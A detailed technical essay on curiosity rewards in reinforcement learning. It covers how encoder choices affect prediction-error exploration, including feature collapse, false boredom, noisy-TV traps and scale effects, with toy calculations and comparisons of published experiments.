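| Random network | nothing | maybe | maybe | yes |

The "yes" for a VAE's sufficiency is a slight overstatement, since Burda and colleagues call its features only approximately sufficient. Training the encoder in advance and then freezing it would make learned features stable, but the researchers saw no good source of training images. A random agent would collect images mostly from near its starting point, and features learned from those images might not suit the rest of the game.

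### Fifty-four environments without a score

Burda and colleagues then compared these features on 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, a two-player version of Pong, and two mazes. In the main experiments, the agents trained on the curiosity reward alone, and the researchers used game scores only to evaluate the agents.

They also removed the signal that marks the end of a game for the training algorithm, because it can reveal the task. An agent that receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive scores well in Breakout without any curiosity. With the signal removed, dying is just another transition, one that returns the agent to the start of the game.

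Agents that predicted pixels did badly everywhere. VAE features were somewhat unstable and did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features, so the full Atari comparison covered only the latter two. Agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored an agent acting at random in 75% of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. For most of the training run, the figures were closer to 71% and 67%.

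Inverse-dynamics features beat random features in 55% of the Atari games, or about 26 of the 48. If each were equally likely to win any given game, inverse-dynamics features would win at least 26 about one time in three. These results therefore give little reason to prefer a learned encoder over an untrained one. Burda and colleagues suggest that Atari images are simple enough for a random network to preserve what matters in them.

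Burda and colleagues found some evidence in favour of learned features in Super Mario Bros. After training on Level 1-1, agents with either random or inverse-dynamics features learned faster on Level 1-2 than agents that started from scratch. On Level 1-3, which has a different colour scheme, only the agents with inverse-dynamics features benefited from the earlier training. The experiment covered only two pairs of levels, and the researchers say the result needs more analysis.

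In the study's most striking result, one Mario agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses without extrinsic reward. It used random features and learned from 2,048 copies of the game at once, and it got much further than an agent that learned from 128 copies. The study's curious agents also trained a hundred times longer on Mario than those of 2017, and with a newer policy-training algorithm, PPO. Most of the gap between 30% of one level and 11 levels presumably comes from the extra training, so the result is weak evidence about the choice of features.

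### Why games may flatter curiosity

These agents scored points even though they weren't rewarded for scoring. Burda and colleagues attribute this partly to game design. Designers lead players through a series of new, increasingly difficult situations, and players who do well see more of them. A reward for unfamiliar situations therefore encourages roughly the same behavior as a reward for points.

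In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and each brick it hits disappears and gives points. As more bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. A curious agent therefore breaks bricks and avoids dying, as a player who wanted points would. Removing the end-of-game signal doesn't change this, because losing the last life still returns the agent to the familiar full wall.

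Even in games, pursuing curiosity doesn't always raise the score. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent can score worse than a random one. In Pong, the agent learned to keep the ball bouncing rather than to win points. When curious agents played both sides, their rallies became so long that the emulator began cycling through random background colours.

So a high game score is evidence of good exploration only where exploring raises the score. It doesn't show that a curious agent would do anything useful in a place not designed for it, such as an office or a forest, where new sights don't come in order of difficulty and failure doesn't return the agent to a first screen it can already predict. The mazes are a somewhat better test because the agent had to reach a specific goal. In the maze without a television, the goal was in the room furthest from the agent's starting point. An agent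 with only the extrinsic reward never found it, while agents that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time, whether they used random or inverse-dynamics features.

### Feature choices in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the 2017 module, sometimes with its original loss weights. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), a study of simulated zebrafish, trains a one-layer encoder on sensory features with β = 0.2. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the module with PPO for tasks with sparse rewards. In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) keep the module but replace its prediction error with a measure of how strongly each observation drives lasting change in the model's parameters. On four navigation tasks, the new measure restored exploration that the original module had lost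 to unpredictable observations, so the module's features evidently don't remove all noise.

*Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) concludes from earlier comparisons that inverse-dynamics features are currently the best option. The Atari results are too close to support that conclusion. The results on the VizDoom task with very sparse rewards and on transfer between Mario levels support it better, though each comes from a few runs in a single game.

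A study of simulated fruit flies shows how varied the choices have become. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the zebrafish paper with the same main title, compares 20 intrinsic rewards and classes 7 of them as curiosity. Its version of the module keeps the 0.8 and 0.2 weights, but the encoder receives features that the policy has already computed from the fly's eyes, antennae and joints. Another method also learns its features from an inverse model. Random network distillation uses a frozen random network as its target, and a contrastive method trains its encoders to match each situation and action with a later moment from the same attempt. In the other three methods, the world models predict the policy's own features directly, and these change as the policy learns. The study judges each method by how closely the agents resemble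 real flies, so it doesn't show which features are best for exploring.

Some newer systems take their prediction targets from vision networks. The reward in *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a study of curiosity in robots, combines the errors of a learned vision model with those of a world model. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) gives a curiosity reward to agents built on vision-language models, which process images and text. It measures prediction error against the output of a visual encoder, and this error disappeared early in training, long before the encoder had fully adapted.

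## How an encoder makes the error vanish

When a prediction error disappears early in training, as it did for the vision-language agents in *What You Think is What You See*, the world model may have learned to predict what the agent sees, or the encoder may have stopped passing on the details the model gets wrong. The error curve can look the same in both cases, and some encoders have a training signal that pushes them to drop those details.

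### Who trains what

Training always pushes the policy to raise the error and the world model to lower it. The encoder has no fixed side, because its training depends on the design of the agent:

| Part of the agent | What trains it | Effect on the prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | the total reward | raises it |
| World model | the prediction error | lowers it |
| Encoder trained on the error | the prediction error | lowers it |
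| Encoder of the 2017 curiosity module, by its formula | inferring the action (weight 0.8) and the prediction error (weight 0.2) | lowers it, but keeps what reveals the action |
| Encoder trained by reconstruction | rebuilding the image | no direct push |
| Encoder shared with the policy | the total reward | can raise it |
| Random encoder | nothing | none |

When the policy and the world model share an encoder, training the policy also changes the encoder. This strengthens features that help the policy find prediction errors, though it doesn't directly enlarge the errors. If a designer let the reward's gradient flow into the encoder, the encoder could increase the reward without limit by magnifying its representation of the coin.

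An encoder trained on the error has an even easier way to improve its score, which is to output less.

### Zero error without knowledge

A collapsed encoder outputs the same features for every observation, so the loss falls to zero once the world model predicts those features. The loss is also zero when an encoder keeps every detail of a deterministic world and the model predicts all of them.

*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes this defect in agents that learn their features by predicting their own future features. It compares this with learning to estimate future reward, where the estimates also train on the agent's own later estimates, but each step adds a reward the agent actually received. Feature prediction has no such link to anything outside the agent. Murphy calls the resulting failure representational collapse.

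A formula in Tao, François-Lavet and Pineau (2020), in *Novelty Search in Representational Space for Sample Efficient Exploration*, shows what the loss leaves out. With H for entropy, the information that the current features and the action give about the next features is

information = H(next features) − H(next features | current features, action)

Training the encoder to reduce the prediction error lowers only the last term. In the lamp-and-coin world, with each side of the switch pressed half the time, the amounts in bits are:

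| The encoder passes on | Entropy of the next features | Entropy given the current features and the press | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| the lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| the lamp and the coin | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| the coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best possible model makes no errors whether the features encode only the lamp or nothing at all, although only the lamp features carry any information. Tao and colleagues therefore add a separate loss that pushes the features of different observations apart. Their agent's reward depends on how far a new observation's features lie from those of earlier ones, not on prediction error.

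Researchers recognized the need for two requirements long before deep networks. In *Discovering Predictable Classifications*, Schmidhuber and Prelinger (1992) looked for classifications of patterns that are predictable but also as specific as possible, for problems where the patterns themselves can't be predicted perfectly. In *A Novel Unsupervised Classification Method* (1993), the network receives pairs of patterns from the same class, without being told what the classes are. It learns to give patterns of one class the same code and patterns of different classes different codes. Without the second requirement, the network could meet the first perfectly by giving every pattern the same code.

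A more recent reimplementation, cybertronai's *predictable-stereo*, calls the approach predictability maximization. Two networks each see a different view of a scene, and the views share only a hidden depth variable with two possible values. The networks' codes agree if both extract the depth, but they also agree if both networks always output the same constant. The page's claim that the codes can agree only if both networks extract the depth is therefore wrong, and the specificity requirement is essential to rule out the constant code.

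### A race between two learners

The existence of a useless solution doesn't mean that training will find it. In the toy world, it depends on how fast the encoder learns compared with the model. Let the encoder output a single feature, w1·c + w2·n, where c is the lamp and n the coin. The world model predicts that the next feature will be k times the press. Since the lamp takes the value of the press, the gap between outcome and prediction is (w1 − k) times the press plus w2 times the coin. The coin is independent of the press, so the average square is

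mean loss = (w1 − k)² + w2²

Gradient steps on the encoder shrink w2 to zero whatever the model does. That is welcome, because it removes the coin.

The lamp's term is more harmful. If w1 starts at 1 and k at 0, and both are trained by small gradient steps at the same rate, the model raises k towards w1 while the encoder lowers w1 towards k. Their sum stays at 1, so they meet at 0.5. The loss is then zero and the model predicts the lamp correctly, but the lamp's signal is half as strong.

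Now suppose the rule reverses, so that the lamp always takes the opposite value of the press. The loss becomes (w1 + k)² + w2², and gradient descent lowers w1 and k together from 0.5 to 0. The encoder then outputs zero for every observation. Further training can't change this, because the gradient at w1 = k = 0 is zero under either rule.

If the encoder learns r times as fast as the model, w1 + r·k stays constant during the first phase, and w1 settles at 1/(1 + r). After the first reversal, w1 − r·k stays constant instead. Each reversal multiplies the size of w1 by |1 − r|/(1 + r) once training has settled again.

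| Encoder's speed relative to the model, r | Size of w1 after first learning the lamp | After one reversal | After five reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

When the encoder learns slowly, the model does most of the learning. An encoder that learns quickly loses most of its signal at the start, then adapts to each reversal mainly by flipping the sign of its output.

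The rule can also change too often for the encoder or the model to settle. Suppose the lamp follows the press in one room and opposes it in another, and the model has no information about which room the agent is in. If the agent spends equal time in both rooms, the mean loss is w1² + k² + w2². The encoder then treats the lamp like the coin, and w1 shrinks to zero for any r above 0.

Each reversal contradicts what the model has learned, and a policy rewarded for prediction error learns to seek out such reversals. An agent that stays with one lamp causes only the initial loss of signal, but an agent that keeps moving to wherever its model fails causes a further loss each time, which can speed up the collapse. A real encoder has many features and might use separate ones for the two rules, so the toy world shows that the effect is possible but gives little indication of its usual size.

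Current systems use the difference in speed deliberately. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) modifies Dreamer, an agent that learns its world model partly by reconstructing images. It replaces reconstruction with feature prediction, uses a stop-gradient on the target, and gives the predictors a higher learning rate to keep them close to their best answer whenever the encoder changes. On Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, Dreamer-CDP scored 16.2%, compared with 14.5% for Dreamer. Without the feature-prediction loss, its score fell to 3.2%. These scores don't show whether the features had collapsed or how much the higher learning rate contributed.

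### Collapse in real networks

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, observed a complete collapse in one experiment on Atari games. They trained the encoder on only two losses: the error of a world model that predicts the next features, and the error of a second model that predicts the extrinsic reward. A separate network learned to play from the resulting features without changing them.

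The encoder's output went to zero for every observation. Gelada and colleagues enlarged the training batches from 32 to 100 examples to include more varied rewards, but the agent performed as well as one with an untrained random encoder only after they also added a reconstruction loss. The output may have settled on zero partly because they trained the world model to predict zero features at the end of a game.

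They had not expected this, because the same two losses had worked in DonutWorld, a simple environment they had built. There the agent sees a track as a 32-by-32-pixel image and earns a reward for running clockwise around it. Early in training, the features fell close to zero and the reward error rose accordingly. After a few thousand iterations, the encoder learned features that were both predictable and informative, and that matched the agent's position on the track.

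The reward loss made that escape possible. Gelada and colleagues proved that if both losses are zero everywhere, two situations with different expected rewards can't have the same features, at least for policies whose expected reward varies smoothly with the features. This guarantee doesn't help an agent without extrinsic reward, because every situation then has an expected extrinsic reward of zero, and a constant encoder makes both losses zero. An agent with a sparse reward is in the same position before it first finds the reward, which is the period when it most needs curiosity.

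Feature prediction did not cause this harm when other losses also shaped the encoder. Gelada and colleagues added both losses to C51, an agent that learns to estimate future scores, and also trained the encoder to improve those estimates. The agent's scores improved on most of 60 Atari games.

Tang and colleagues deliberately induced a milder collapse. They generated 100 random environments and gave each state two features. Each feature's values across all states formed a vector, and the two vectors started at right angles. A stop-gradient kept the target fixed during each encoder update, and the predictor was always the best possible one for the current features. The vectors stayed nearly at right angles. When the researchers let the gradient flow into the target, or added noise to the predictor, the vectors began to line up, so the two features carried increasingly similar information.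 Even with the stop-gradient and the best possible predictor, the features collapsed somewhat when the learning steps weren't very small.

Even with a perfect predictor, the encoder collapsed once the gradient could reach the target. In the toy lamp example it would not have collapsed, because a perfect model of the lamp leaves no error for the encoder to remove. Randomness probably explains the difference. When the next state is partly random, even a perfect predictor leaves some error, and the encoder can reduce it by dropping distinctions between states.

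Neither group gave its agents a curiosity reward. Their experiments show that trained encoders collapse, but only the toy calculation supports the claim that a curious policy speeds up the collapse.

### What can go missing

A constant output loses everything. Other encoders lose less, and the remaining features can make the damage harder to notice.

An encoder can scale down its features without losing any distinction between states. With w1 = 0.01, it still separates the lamp's two states perfectly. But a model that can't predict the lamp now has a squared error of 0.0001 instead of 1, so the agent gets almost no reward for studying it.

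An encoder can also lose some dimensions and keep others. In Tang and colleagues' runs, two features ended up carrying only as much information as one. The toy calculation suggests that the distinctions most at risk are those the model learns most slowly, which are the ones a curious agent should be studying. Suppose a second lamp follows a rule that the model learns fifty times more slowly. If r is 0.1 for the easy lamp, it is 5 for the hard one, and the two signals settle at 0.91 and 0.17. For the hard lamp, the encoder closes five-sixths of the gap by shrinking its output, and the model closes only a sixth by learning.

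Finally, features may omit what the agent can't control, even when the encoder never trains on the prediction error. For example, features learned by inferring the agent's actions can leave out another driver's car. Similarly, Gelada and colleagues tested a version of DonutWorld with four identical tracks, where the agent starts on one at random and can't switch, and found that the trained features were almost the same on all four. Leaving out the track is efficient for earning DonutWorld's reward, which doesn't depend on it. But a curious agent with this encoder would earn no curiosity reward for seeing the other three tracks after learning the first.

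Inferring actions may also be too weak a training signal to make an encoder keep much else. Ermolov and Sebe (2020), in *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, trained such an encoder on 400,000 observations from a random agent in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. It inferred the right action about 15% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. When they plotted the features along one path through a room, several distant points of the path were mixed together. The low accuracy is stronger evidence than the plot, because flattening 32 features into two dimensions can itself push points together. If the images barely reveal the action, the inverse loss changes little when the encoder drops information, so a forward loss that also trains the encoder can remove more of it.

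Ermolov and Sebe train a curious agent's encoder to produce similar features for frames close in time. A constant output would also minimize this loss. They point out this degenerate solution and prevent it by whitening the features, which forces them to stay spread out.

### False boredom

An agent whose encoder is collapsing can look like a fast learner. With the step size used earlier, two updates of the model alone cut the lamp's error from 1.00 to 0.41. If the encoder trains at the same rate, two updates cut the error to 0.13, because the model's prediction and the encoder's output move toward each other. The agent then collects a total reward of about 1.6 from the lamp instead of 2.8, and someone watching the error curve might conclude that it has a better world model.

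The loss of reward grows each time the lamp's rule reverses. With a fixed encoder and enough time to relearn the lamp between reversals, the error starts at 4 every time, because the model predicts +1 and gets −1, or vice versa. With an encoder that learns a tenth as fast as the model, the error starts at 3.3 on the first reversal and 0.44 on the sixth. The agent's predictions about the lamp are just as wrong each time, but it gets less reward for returning.

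This is false boredom, in which the agent stops exploring a place because the encoder's features no longer show what it hasn't learned there. In the corridor of twenty doors, an agent with constant features would earn no curiosity reward for opening the first door, since the views on both sides of it would have the same features.

Pathak and colleagues compared their Mario agent's decline on Level 3 to boredom. Their explanation, that the agent had nothing left to learn, is plausible, but a low curiosity reward isn't enough to confirm it, because the reward would also be low if the encoder had stopped distinguishing between frames.

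Such cases are harder to spot when designers divide the curiosity reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation, a common adjustment that lets one value of η work in many environments. If all the features shrink to a hundredth of their size, every squared error shrinks to a ten-thousandth, and the estimated standard deviation eventually does too. If only the scale has changed, the divided reward therefore returns to its previous value.

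When the encoder has lost nearly all information, the same division magnifies the small remaining error, which may come from rounding or small fluctuations in training. The policy then receives a reward of normal size that has almost nothing to do with the world. The divided rewards would look normal in a log, so it helps to record the raw error as well.

### The random-noise control

As a check on degenerate solutions, Pathak and colleagues replaced the curiosity module's reward with random numbers on the sparse VizDoom task. They tried uniform, Gaussian and Laplacian noise with a range of settings. None of these agents reached the vest, and they conclude that their module "does not learn degenerate solutions."

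The check does rule out one alternative explanation, that any fluctuating reward would have disrupted the policy enough for the agent to reach the vest by luck. It is a suitable comparison for an encoder that passes on only noise. A collapsed encoder's error is close to zero and hardly fluctuates, so the better comparison is the agent without any curiosity reward, which also failed on this task. Since the full module succeeded, its features can't have been constant the whole time the agent was learning to reach the vest.

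An agent can succeed at the task even if its encoder has milder failures, such as a shrinking scale or a few lost distinctions, or collapses after the policy has learned the route. Nor does success show that training improved the encoder, because Burda and colleagues' agents with untrained random encoders also learned to reach the goal in their maze. Measuring the features might have shown whether the encoder caused the failed runs on the very sparse task.

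### Checking the features

The direct way to detect collapse is to examine the encoder's features, preferably on a fixed set of varied observations. If the features are tested only on the agent's latest observations, low variance may just mean that the agent has been facing a wall.

The simplest measurement is the variance of each feature, which is zero for a constant encoder and falls steadily as the scale shrinks. Dividing the prediction error by the total variance is also useful, because the ratio is 1 at any scale if the model predicts no better than the average of the features. With w1 = 0.01 and an untrained model, the error of 0.0001 looks like near-perfect knowledge, but the variance is also 0.0001, so the ratio is 1.

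Variance can stay high while several features merge into one. The effective rank measures this by estimating how many independent directions the features use. In one common version, the variance along each direction (an eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix) is divided by the total to give a share p, and

effective rank = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. Tang and colleagues used a related measure, the cosine of the angle between two features' lists of values. Neither measure depends on the overall scale, so neither can replace the variance.

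A low rank isn't always a fault. In Ivashkov and colleagues' simplest scene, the features varied along only two directions, which was all they needed. To judge whether a rank is too low, a researcher has to know roughly how many things in the environment the features should describe.

Probes test for those things one at a time. A probe is a small model that trains on the finished features, without changing them, to read off a known variable such as the agent's position or the state of the lamp. It needs the true value of the variable, which a simulator can usually supply. Together, the measurements separate the four kinds of loss:

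| What has happened | Feature variance | Effective rank | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output | zero | undefined | fails for every variable |
| Shrinking scale | falls | unchanged | still succeeds |
| Lost dimensions | may look normal | falls | fails for the lost variables |
| Omission of what the agent can't control | may look normal | may look normal | fails for the omitted variables |

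A successful probe shows that the features contain a variable, but not that the agent gets any reward for studying it. A probe can multiply a tiny signal by any factor, while the curiosity reward uses the features at their actual scale. A probe can therefore detect a lamp with w1 = 0.01, but the lamp adds at most 0.0004 to the reward, even when the model confidently predicts the wrong state.

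## How the error stays high when nothing is left to learn

A collapsing encoder makes the curiosity reward fall too early. In the opposite failure, the reward stays high for something the agent can't learn. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons why a prediction error may be high. The model may have seen few similar examples, the outcome may be partly random, the model may lack information or be too limited to represent the outcome, or training may have failed to find the best available model. Only a shortage of examples makes the error a good guide to where the agent should explore. The other three causes can keep the error high indefinitely, and the encoder has some influence over all of them.

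### From white noise to the remote control

The usual example of randomness is a television showing white noise. Schmidhuber describes an agent stuck in front of such a screen, where its world model always makes large errors. He says the errors may stay large because the environment is random or because the model lacks the computing power to predict it. His 1991 remedy was to reward decreases in the error, which gives the agent no reward in front of the screen.

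Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) add a remote control in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*. In their thought experiment, a maze contains a valuable goal and a TV, and every press of the remote shows a random image, perhaps from a fixed set. They call an agent that stays there pressing the remote a "couch potato". If the set is fixed, the images become familiar after enough presses, but the agent's model still can't predict which one comes next. With 32 equally likely images, even a perfect model has a surprisal of 5 bits at every press.

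This trap doesn't depend on an encoder. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (2021), Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues trained a network on pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The network's squared error stayed much larger on the pairs that began with a 1. They then counted how many different states an agent visited in small grid worlds of four and six rooms. Rewarding squared prediction error helped the agent explore when there was no noisy TV, but it explored little when its own actions could trigger one. An agent whose reward subtracted the noise its model predicted kept exploring even with the TV.

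*A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Kim and Kim, 2024) still describes existing curiosity methods as vulnerable to noisy TVs. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (Li, 2026) calls the preference for unpredictable observations a central trap.

### The maze with a television

Burda and colleagues hadn't seen this problem in their curious agents in games, so they built an environment to demonstrate it. In their maze of nine rooms, the agent can move forward, turn its view 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it receives an extrinsic reward of 1 for reaching the distant goal. They added a TV and an action that switches it to a random channel, then trained agents with random features and agents with inverse-dynamics features.

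The TV drastically slowed learning with both kinds of features. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently, but only after much longer training.

Later accounts make the result sound more absolute. According to Savinov and colleagues, the agent in this maze "learns to switch channels forever". Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, also write that a surprise-seeking agent would eventually stay in front of the TV forever. The theory predicts this for an agent with no other reward, but the agents in the maze were also rewarded for reaching the goal. The experiment shows that a TV can severely hinder exploration. It doesn't show how often an agent escapes, since the study generally averaged only three runs per curve.

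### Why inverse features let the picture in

Inverse-dynamics features can omit leaves moving in the wind, because their motion doesn't help identify the agent's action. But they tend to keep the picture on a TV the agent controls, because a change in the picture is excellent evidence that the agent has just pressed the remote.

To see the effect, suppose the coin in the toy world now lies still until the agent flips it, and the agent flips it at half of the steps and waits at the rest. If the encoder drops the coin, the inverse model can only guess whether the agent flipped or waited, and its loss is 0.69. If the encoder keeps the coin, a change in the coin, which occurs at a quarter of the steps, proves that the agent flipped it. At the other steps, the chance that the agent flipped it is one in three, and the average inverse loss falls to 0.48.

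The forward loss is 0.25 if the encoder keeps the coin and 0 if it drops it, again with feature values of +1 and −1. With the weights of the 2017 curiosity module, 0.8 and 0.2, the total loss is 0.43 with the coin and 0.55 without it, so training favours keeping it. With the same weights, dropping the coin gave the lower loss when the coin was flipped at every step regardless of the agent's action. A TV with many channels favours keeping the noise even more strongly, because nearly every press changes the picture.

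Burda and colleagues' encoder receives four frames at a time, so its features could record only whether the picture had just changed, which is easy to predict from the action. But features that contain the whole picture lower the inverse loss just as well.

Savinov and colleagues found a similar problem without adding a TV. They trained agents in DMLab, a simulator of 3-D mazes, where one of the nine standard actions fires a gadget. An agent with the 2017 module learned to fire at the walls until it ran out of ammunition, although this didn't help it find the goal. Savinov and Lillicrap explain that the result of firing at a wall should be predictable in theory, but that predicting it seems to take more knowledge of physics than a standard agent has. So the gadget worked like a noisy TV because of the model's limits rather than any randomness in the result.

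The module still had some value when there was a goal to find. On a version of the task with the start and the goal far apart, its average reward was 11.2, compared with 8.6 without curiosity, though the results varied too much for this difference to mean a lot. When Savinov and colleagues removed the goal reward, the module did real harm. They measured how much of the maze each agent covered, averaged over 30 runs:

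| Agent | Coverage with the gadget | Coverage without the gadget |
|---|---|---|
| No curiosity reward | 191 | 217 |
| The 2017 module | 72 | 87 |
| Savinov and colleagues' own method | 475 | 492 |

The agent with the module covered less than half as much of the maze as an agent with no reward. Its coverage rose early in training and then fell. Removing the gadget helped little, so firing can't have been the main reason. Savinov and colleagues suspect from the videos that the agent stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes most of the view. The simulator also generated new textures for every attempt, which would have kept the model from memorizing them.

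### An encoder trained to raise the error

So far the encoder has only let noise through. To see what an encoder can add, take the original toy world again, where the mean error is (w1 − k)² + w2², with w1 and w2 as the encoder's weights on the lamp and the coin, and k as the world model's parameter. Once the model has learned the lamp, k equals w1 and only w2² remains. Suppose now that training the encoder raises this error instead of lowering it, within a fixed budget of w1² + w2² = 1:

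| Weight on the lamp, w1 | Weight on the coin, w2 | Error after the model has learned the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Training therefore ends with features that encode only the coin, which the agent cannot influence. The agent receives an average reward of 1 per step forever, but this reward is the same whichever way it presses the switch, so the policy learns no more from it than from the constant zero reward of a collapsed encoder.

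Without the budget, the error has no upper limit. With a step size of 0.1, each update of the encoder multiplies w2 by 1.2 and the coin's error by 1.44. If w2 starts at 0.1, 25 updates raise the error from 0.01 to about 91. In alignment theory, a delusion box is a device that lets an agent control its own observations. An encoder like this one would work much like a delusion box inside the agent.

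Such an encoder can also keep the model from ever learning to predict the lamp. Training moves k towards w1 but also moves w1 away from k. If w1 starts at 1 and k at 0, and both learn at the same rate, each rises by 0.2 at every update, and the lamp's error stays at 1. If the encoder learns r times as fast as the model, with r below 1, k catches up with w1 when both reach 1/(1 − r). If r is above 1, the gap keeps growing.

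Researchers have trained encoders to raise a prediction error on purpose. In Schmidhuber's predictability minimization (1991), a predictor predicts each of the encoder's features from the others, and the encoder learns to maximize the prediction error. The features must lie between 0 and 1, which limits the error, and training pushes each feature towards 0 or 1. At the best solution, every feature varies as much as it can and is independent of the others.

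With two features, predictability minimization could keep both the lamp and the coin, because neither helps to predict the other. A curious agent's world model also receives the press as input, so it can predict the lamp, and an encoder trained against that model drops the lamp. Predictability minimization therefore shows that researchers can train an encoder against a predictor, but it doesn't show what would happen in a curious agent.

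### Growing scale

Multiplying every feature by 10 multiplies every squared error by 100. Growth in the features can also bring back an error that the model had eliminated. If the model predicts the lamp perfectly at w1 = 1 and the encoder then doubles w1, the error returns to 1, its value before training.

Dividing the reward by its running standard deviation corrects for slow growth that affects the whole environment equally. It doesn't help when the features are ten times larger in one room than in another, because the same noise produces a hundred times the reward in the room with larger features. For their mazes, Burda and colleagues used batch normalization, which rescales each feature to a standard mean and variance, to keep the scale of the reward consistent across the environment.

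This rescaling can itself inflate the error. Suppose a feature would be constant except for faint camera noise. Normalization amplifies that noise until the feature varies as much as any other, and the model can't predict the noise. If one in ten of the 512 features that Burda and colleagues used were like this, the squared error summed over features could never fall below about 51 on average. This is only arithmetic, but it is a reason to check how large the features are before normalization.

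### Drifting features

An encoder can also keep the error high at a constant scale if its features change faster than the world model can follow. Suppose the toy world has two lamps, each with its own switch, and the encoder outputs one weighted mixture of them. Training keeps rotating the weights, so that the feature shows mostly one lamp, then a blend, then mostly the other. At any moment, someone who knew the current weights could predict the feature perfectly from the two presses. But the model closes only a fifth of the gap at each update, so it is always behind:

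| Rotation per update | Error that remains |
|---|---|
| 1° | 0.008 |
| 5° | 0.17 |
| 10° | 0.47 |
| 45° | 1.15 |

These figures assume that the rotation is steady and that every update follows the average gradient. At 45 degrees per update, the trained model does worse than one that always predicts zero, which would have an error of 1.

Burda and colleagues give stability as one reason random features did so well in their experiments. This is plausible, but their scores don't show how much of the error with learned features came from drift, because the learned and random features also differed in other ways.

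### Scrambled features

An encoder can also turn a predictable world into one that the model can't predict. Suppose the encoder outputs the product of the two lamps from before, which is +1 when they match and −1 when they don't. The two presses completely determine the product, but a world model that can only add up a multiple of each press can't represent it. Its best prediction is 0, and its error stays at 1 however long it trains, although nothing in the world is random and the encoder never changes. An encoder trained to raise this model's error would therefore output the product rather than the state of either lamp. If the model could also multiply the two presses, the error would fall to zero.

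The encoder can also keep the error high by leaving out something the model needs as input, such as a dial that determines what the lamp does next. Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm, an overly simple model or a partial view of the environment can cause the same problem as randomness.

The gadget in DMLab follows a rule too complicated for the model to learn, but the difficulty seems to come from the game's physics. The experiment gives no evidence that the encoder made the rule harder to learn.

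### Finding the cause

Mavor-Parker and colleagues point out that a curious agent observes only its total error, which includes both noise and the model's own shortcomings. A researcher can learn more by replaying a recorded stretch of the agent's experience. If the error falls when the researcher freezes the encoder but keeps training the world model, drift in the encoder's features was keeping it high. If a larger world model predicts the same features better, the original model was too limited. If the error and the variance of the features have risen together, the cause may be the features' larger scale.

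An error that remains after all these tests is probably due to chance, but it could also come from missing input, as with the simulated coin, or from a rule that even the larger model can't learn.

### Where the pressure comes from

There are at least three ways a curious agent's encoder can come under pressure to raise the prediction error, even though few designers would deliberately train it to do so. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

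Sharing layers between the encoder and the policy can keep the error high. The gradient of the error trained Schmidhuber's first controller directly, but it changed the agent's actions and not the features to be predicted. In most later agents, the error can influence those features only indirectly, by serving as a reward for the policy. Training may strengthen the features that the policy uses to recognize a TV, and if the world model has to predict those same features, noise on the screen produces a larger error.

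This indirect effect is an inference from how training works, and none of these experiments demonstrates it. Several designs rule it out. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' world model shares no parameters with the policy, Oh and colleagues compute the curiosity reward separately from the policy network, and Li trains each module on its own objective. The effect remains possible in three of the methods in the 2026 fruit-fly study, because their world models predict the policy's own features.

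Designers can also apply the pressure by choosing encoders according to the reward the agent earns, even if no gradient reaches the encoder. Suppose a designer tries 20 encoders in the toy world, each with a random mixture of lamp and coin and the same total budget, and keeps the one that still gives the agent the most curiosity reward after training. In about 19 cases out of 20, the chosen encoder's error is above 0.95, which means that its feature is almost entirely coin.

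This risk is also inferred. The documented practice of Savinov and colleagues is safer, because they tuned their methods by the task reward and, in DMLab, used separate levels for tuning and for the final tests. A designer whose agent has no task can't do this, and may be tempted to tune by the curiosity reward instead.

The best-documented influence is the policy's choice of training data, because an encoder that keeps training during exploration learns from whatever the agent looks at. Savinov and colleagues compared two versions of a network that judges whether two observations lie within a few steps of each other. One version learned from a random agent's experience, and the other from the policy's experience while the policy was still learning. When the start and the goal were far apart, the agent's average reward was 24.7 with the random agent's data and 40.5 with the policy's. Data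 from the policy can therefore improve an encoder considerably, at least when the reward doesn't depend on prediction error.

With a reward for prediction error, the same feedback could do harm. Suppose the lamp and the coin are in different rooms, and whichever one is out of sight reads as 0. The encoder is linear, has a single feature and trains by reconstruction, so it keeps whichever object varies more across its training data. The agent divides its time equally at first, then learns the lamp and begins to prefer the coin. Once it spends more than half its time with the coin, the best feature for reconstruction encodes only the coin. From then on, the agent can earn no reward in the lamp's room, even if the lamp starts to follow a new rule.

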